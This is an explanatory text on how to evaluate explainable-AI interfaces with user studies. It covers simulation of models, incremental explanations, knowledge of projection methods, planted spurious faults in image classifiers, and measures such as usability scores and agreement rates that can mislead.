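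### Simulating a model and catching its mistakes

Someone who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when that output is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested both abilities in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. They used a linear regression model that predicted New York apartment prices, but the same design would work for a classifier.

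In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw the same apartments. One group had no model. The other four groups saw the same predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Any difference between these four groups therefore had to come from how the model was presented. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the real price. The researchers had run a pilot to work out how many people they needed.

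People who saw two features with their coefficients were best at guessing the model's predictions. They were also more confident in the model than people who saw eight features and no coefficients, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, even on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though they should have had the best chance of spotting the error. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

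Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In their fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved people's estimates, and among those who saw it, showing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and again the coefficients did no detectable harm. An interface could easily flag unusual cases and ask for the analyst's own judgment first.

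People with a model made better estimates than people without one on ordinary apartments, but worse estimates on another unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers could tell that the model itself had pulled people towards a bad price only because they had a group without a model for comparison.

### Adding detail in steps

A drill-down assumes that people learn better when details come after a simple summary. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, tested a related idea with a model that predicted house prices. They explained it to 160 people in one of four ways:

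- a single set of weights for all houses
- two separate sets, one for houses under 2,500 square feet and one for larger houses
- a base set for the smaller houses, with a few adjustments for the larger ones
- a new set of weights for every house

In each of 30 trials, participants predicted the model's price without the explanation, then with it, and then saw the answer. Without the explanation, people who had learned the single set were off by $270,100 on average, compared with $172,600 for the other three groups. With the explanation, the errors fell to $145,100 and $66,000. The base-and-adjustments group was about as accurate as the group with two separate sets and about as fast as the group with a single set. Without the explanation, the base-and-adjustments and single-set groups averaged 46.8 seconds per prediction, and the other two averaged 55.7.

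Both accuracy and time had to be measured, because the adjustments had an advantage over two separate sets only in time, while the single set's poor results showed only in accuracy. But this comparison is harder to interpret than the one with the apartments. The single set of weights was a worse approximation of the model, so its users had poorer information as well as a simpler display.

The benefits for memory were also limited. Bo and colleagues found a notable difference only in how well people recalled the constant that the explanation added to every price, and even on that measure the adjustments were not significantly better than two separate sets. Of the 496 people who took the screening questions, 336 failed. At that rate, a study with 126 participants has to screen about 390 people, and its results apply only to people who would pass the screening.

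People's actions in an interface can also be scored as right or wrong. In *Outcome-Explorer*, Hoque and Mueller (2021) compared SHAP with their own tool, which draws a model as a diagram of causes and effects. Eighteen people without machine-learning expertise changed features to see how the outcome responded. With the diagram, they made 47% fewer changes to features that had no effect on the outcome than they did with SHAP. This measure is more informative than a rating, but the diagram may have made the irrelevant features obvious without teaching people much about the others.

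### Knowing the method behind the chart

People may fail a test because they don't understand the method that produced the chart, even if the chart is clear. In *Model Literacy*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with two projection methods, principal component analysis and t-SNE, which keeps similar items close together but distorts larger distances. They recruited 47 university students and kept the 44 whose response times were plausible.

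The students first answered five questions about reading an ordinary scatterplot. For each method, they then answered five questions about how it works and ten that required using it to analyze wine data. One t-SNE question tested whether they knew that the distance between two wines on the map may not reflect how different the wines are.

| Questions | PCA | t-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a scatterplot | 97% (asked once) | 97% (asked once) |
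| How the method works | 68% | 71% |
| Using it to analyze data | 58% | 57% |
| Correlation between the last two | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.80) | 0.45 (0.18 to 0.66) |

Nearly all the students could read the dots, but they got more than 40% of the analysis questions wrong. Students who knew more about a method used it better, and the 95% intervals in the last row exclude zero for both methods.

This doesn't prove that the knowledge caused the success. Students who are good at mathematics, or who tried harder, would do well on both kinds of question even if knowing the method made no difference. The questions about the method always came first, so they may have given hints about the analysis. Some students had also been told in advance to review the two methods. Adjusting for this notice barely changed the correlations, but it can't account for how much each student studied, which nobody recorded.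 The measure of knowledge is also rough, because it used only five questions on how each method works.

The researchers could settle the question with an experiment that gives a random half of the students a short lesson on PCA and the others an equally long lesson on something unrelated, then compares their analysis scores. With the SD of 21 points that Xia and colleagues observed, the experiment would need about 72 students per group to detect a gain of 10 points. It would be worth running before redesigning a projection that people misread, because new colors won't help someone who doesn't know what the distances between points mean.

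The study also suggests that speed can be a misleading measure of success. Students who knew more about PCA took longer over the analysis questions (a correlation of 0.39), perhaps because they had more to think about.

### Planting faults that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately introduced faults into image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos. Before training, they added a text tag or striped pattern to the images of one class, or blurred their backgrounds.

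They then checked that the fault was present by adding the mark to images that the classifier had put in other classes and measuring how often this moved the image into the marked class. They counted a classifier as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every mark.

For the user study, 200 people rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some knew that it might rely on an irrelevant signal and some didn't. They saw either no explanation or one of three kinds. Heatmaps showed which pixels mattered. Concept scores measured how strongly a class depended on a concept that someone had chosen in advance. The third kind showed the training images with the most influence on a prediction. These are the median ratings:

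| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Normal, warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned and saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty classifier. The explanations helped a little even without a warning, since the median rating fell from 4 to 3 when people saw heatmaps or concept scores for a faulty classifier. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a rating doesn't show whether anyone had found the mark. Asking "What, if anything, is wrong with this classifier?" would have been a more direct test.

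The heatmaps could also highlight the tag when the classifier was normal. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On the dog photos, the simplest heatmap method had a similarity to this map of 0.71 for the faulty classifier and 0.76 for the normal one. Seeing the tag highlighted would therefore have given an analyst no reason to think that the classifier relied on it.

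A planted-fault test needs clean classifiers as well as faulty ones, because people may report faults that aren't there. Suppose 60% of the people using an interface report a fault in the faulty classifier, but 50% also report one in the clean classifier. With a plain table, the figures are 40% and 10%. The interface group reported the real fault more often, but the table group was much better at telling the two classifiers apart. Tests with yes-or-no results also need many participants. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who find a fault takes about 90 people per group.

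Most students in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf experiment spotted the snow, which seems to conflict with these results, but snow is easy to see and the photos were chosen to reveal it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible fault that someone already suspects. To find an unsuspected fault, an analyst has to open a case that contains it and recognize that something is wrong. A concept score helps only if someone thought to test that concept. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

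*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score explanation methods on detecting unknown signals and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective. That would be encouraging for automatic checks, but people may not notice a difference that shows up in a score, so the methods would still need to be tested with users.

A detection rate from planted faults also shows how far to trust an inspection that finds nothing. Suppose 30% of a team's classifiers have a serious fault, and its analysts find 40% of planted faults and never raise a false alarm. After a clean inspection, the chance of a serious fault is still 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.70), or about 20%. If the analysts found 90% of planted faults, it would be about 4%. These figures are probably too low for faults nobody suspects, because researchers can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

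### Measures that mislead

**Usability scores** and similar ratings can hide large differences in understanding. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study rated all four explanations about equally helpful, although people with the single set of weights made errors almost $100,000 larger. In Baer and colleagues' study, 37% of the people with the least accurate heatmaps agreed that they understood how the classifier worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guesses. Across all the groups, each rating's correlation with accuracy was at most 0.24. A low usability score is still worth acting on, because people who can't operate an interface won't learn much from it.

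**Counts of insights** are popular in visual analytics because, as Xia and colleagues point out, they capture a wider range of results than accuracy and time on fixed tasks. But a false insight counts as much as a true one, and people who explore data freely report many false ones. Suppose one analyst reports ten findings about a classifier, of which four are true, and another reports five, all true. The first analyst scores higher but would send developers to fix six problems that don't exist. Researchers who count insights should check each one on held-out data and report the false ones separately.

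**Agreement with the model** doesn't always show understanding of it. In forward simulation, people try to predict the classifier's answer, so a match is a success. When people give their own answer, a match may only mean that they copied the classifier's. Suppose a classifier with two classes is right on 80 of 100 cases. An analyst who always accepts its answer agrees with it 100% of the time and is right 80% of the time. Another analyst corrects 10 of its 20 errors and wrongly overrides it twice, so this analyst agrees with it 88% of the time and is right 88% of the time. A study that measured success by agreement would rank the less accurate analyst higher, and would probably favor the wrong interface too.
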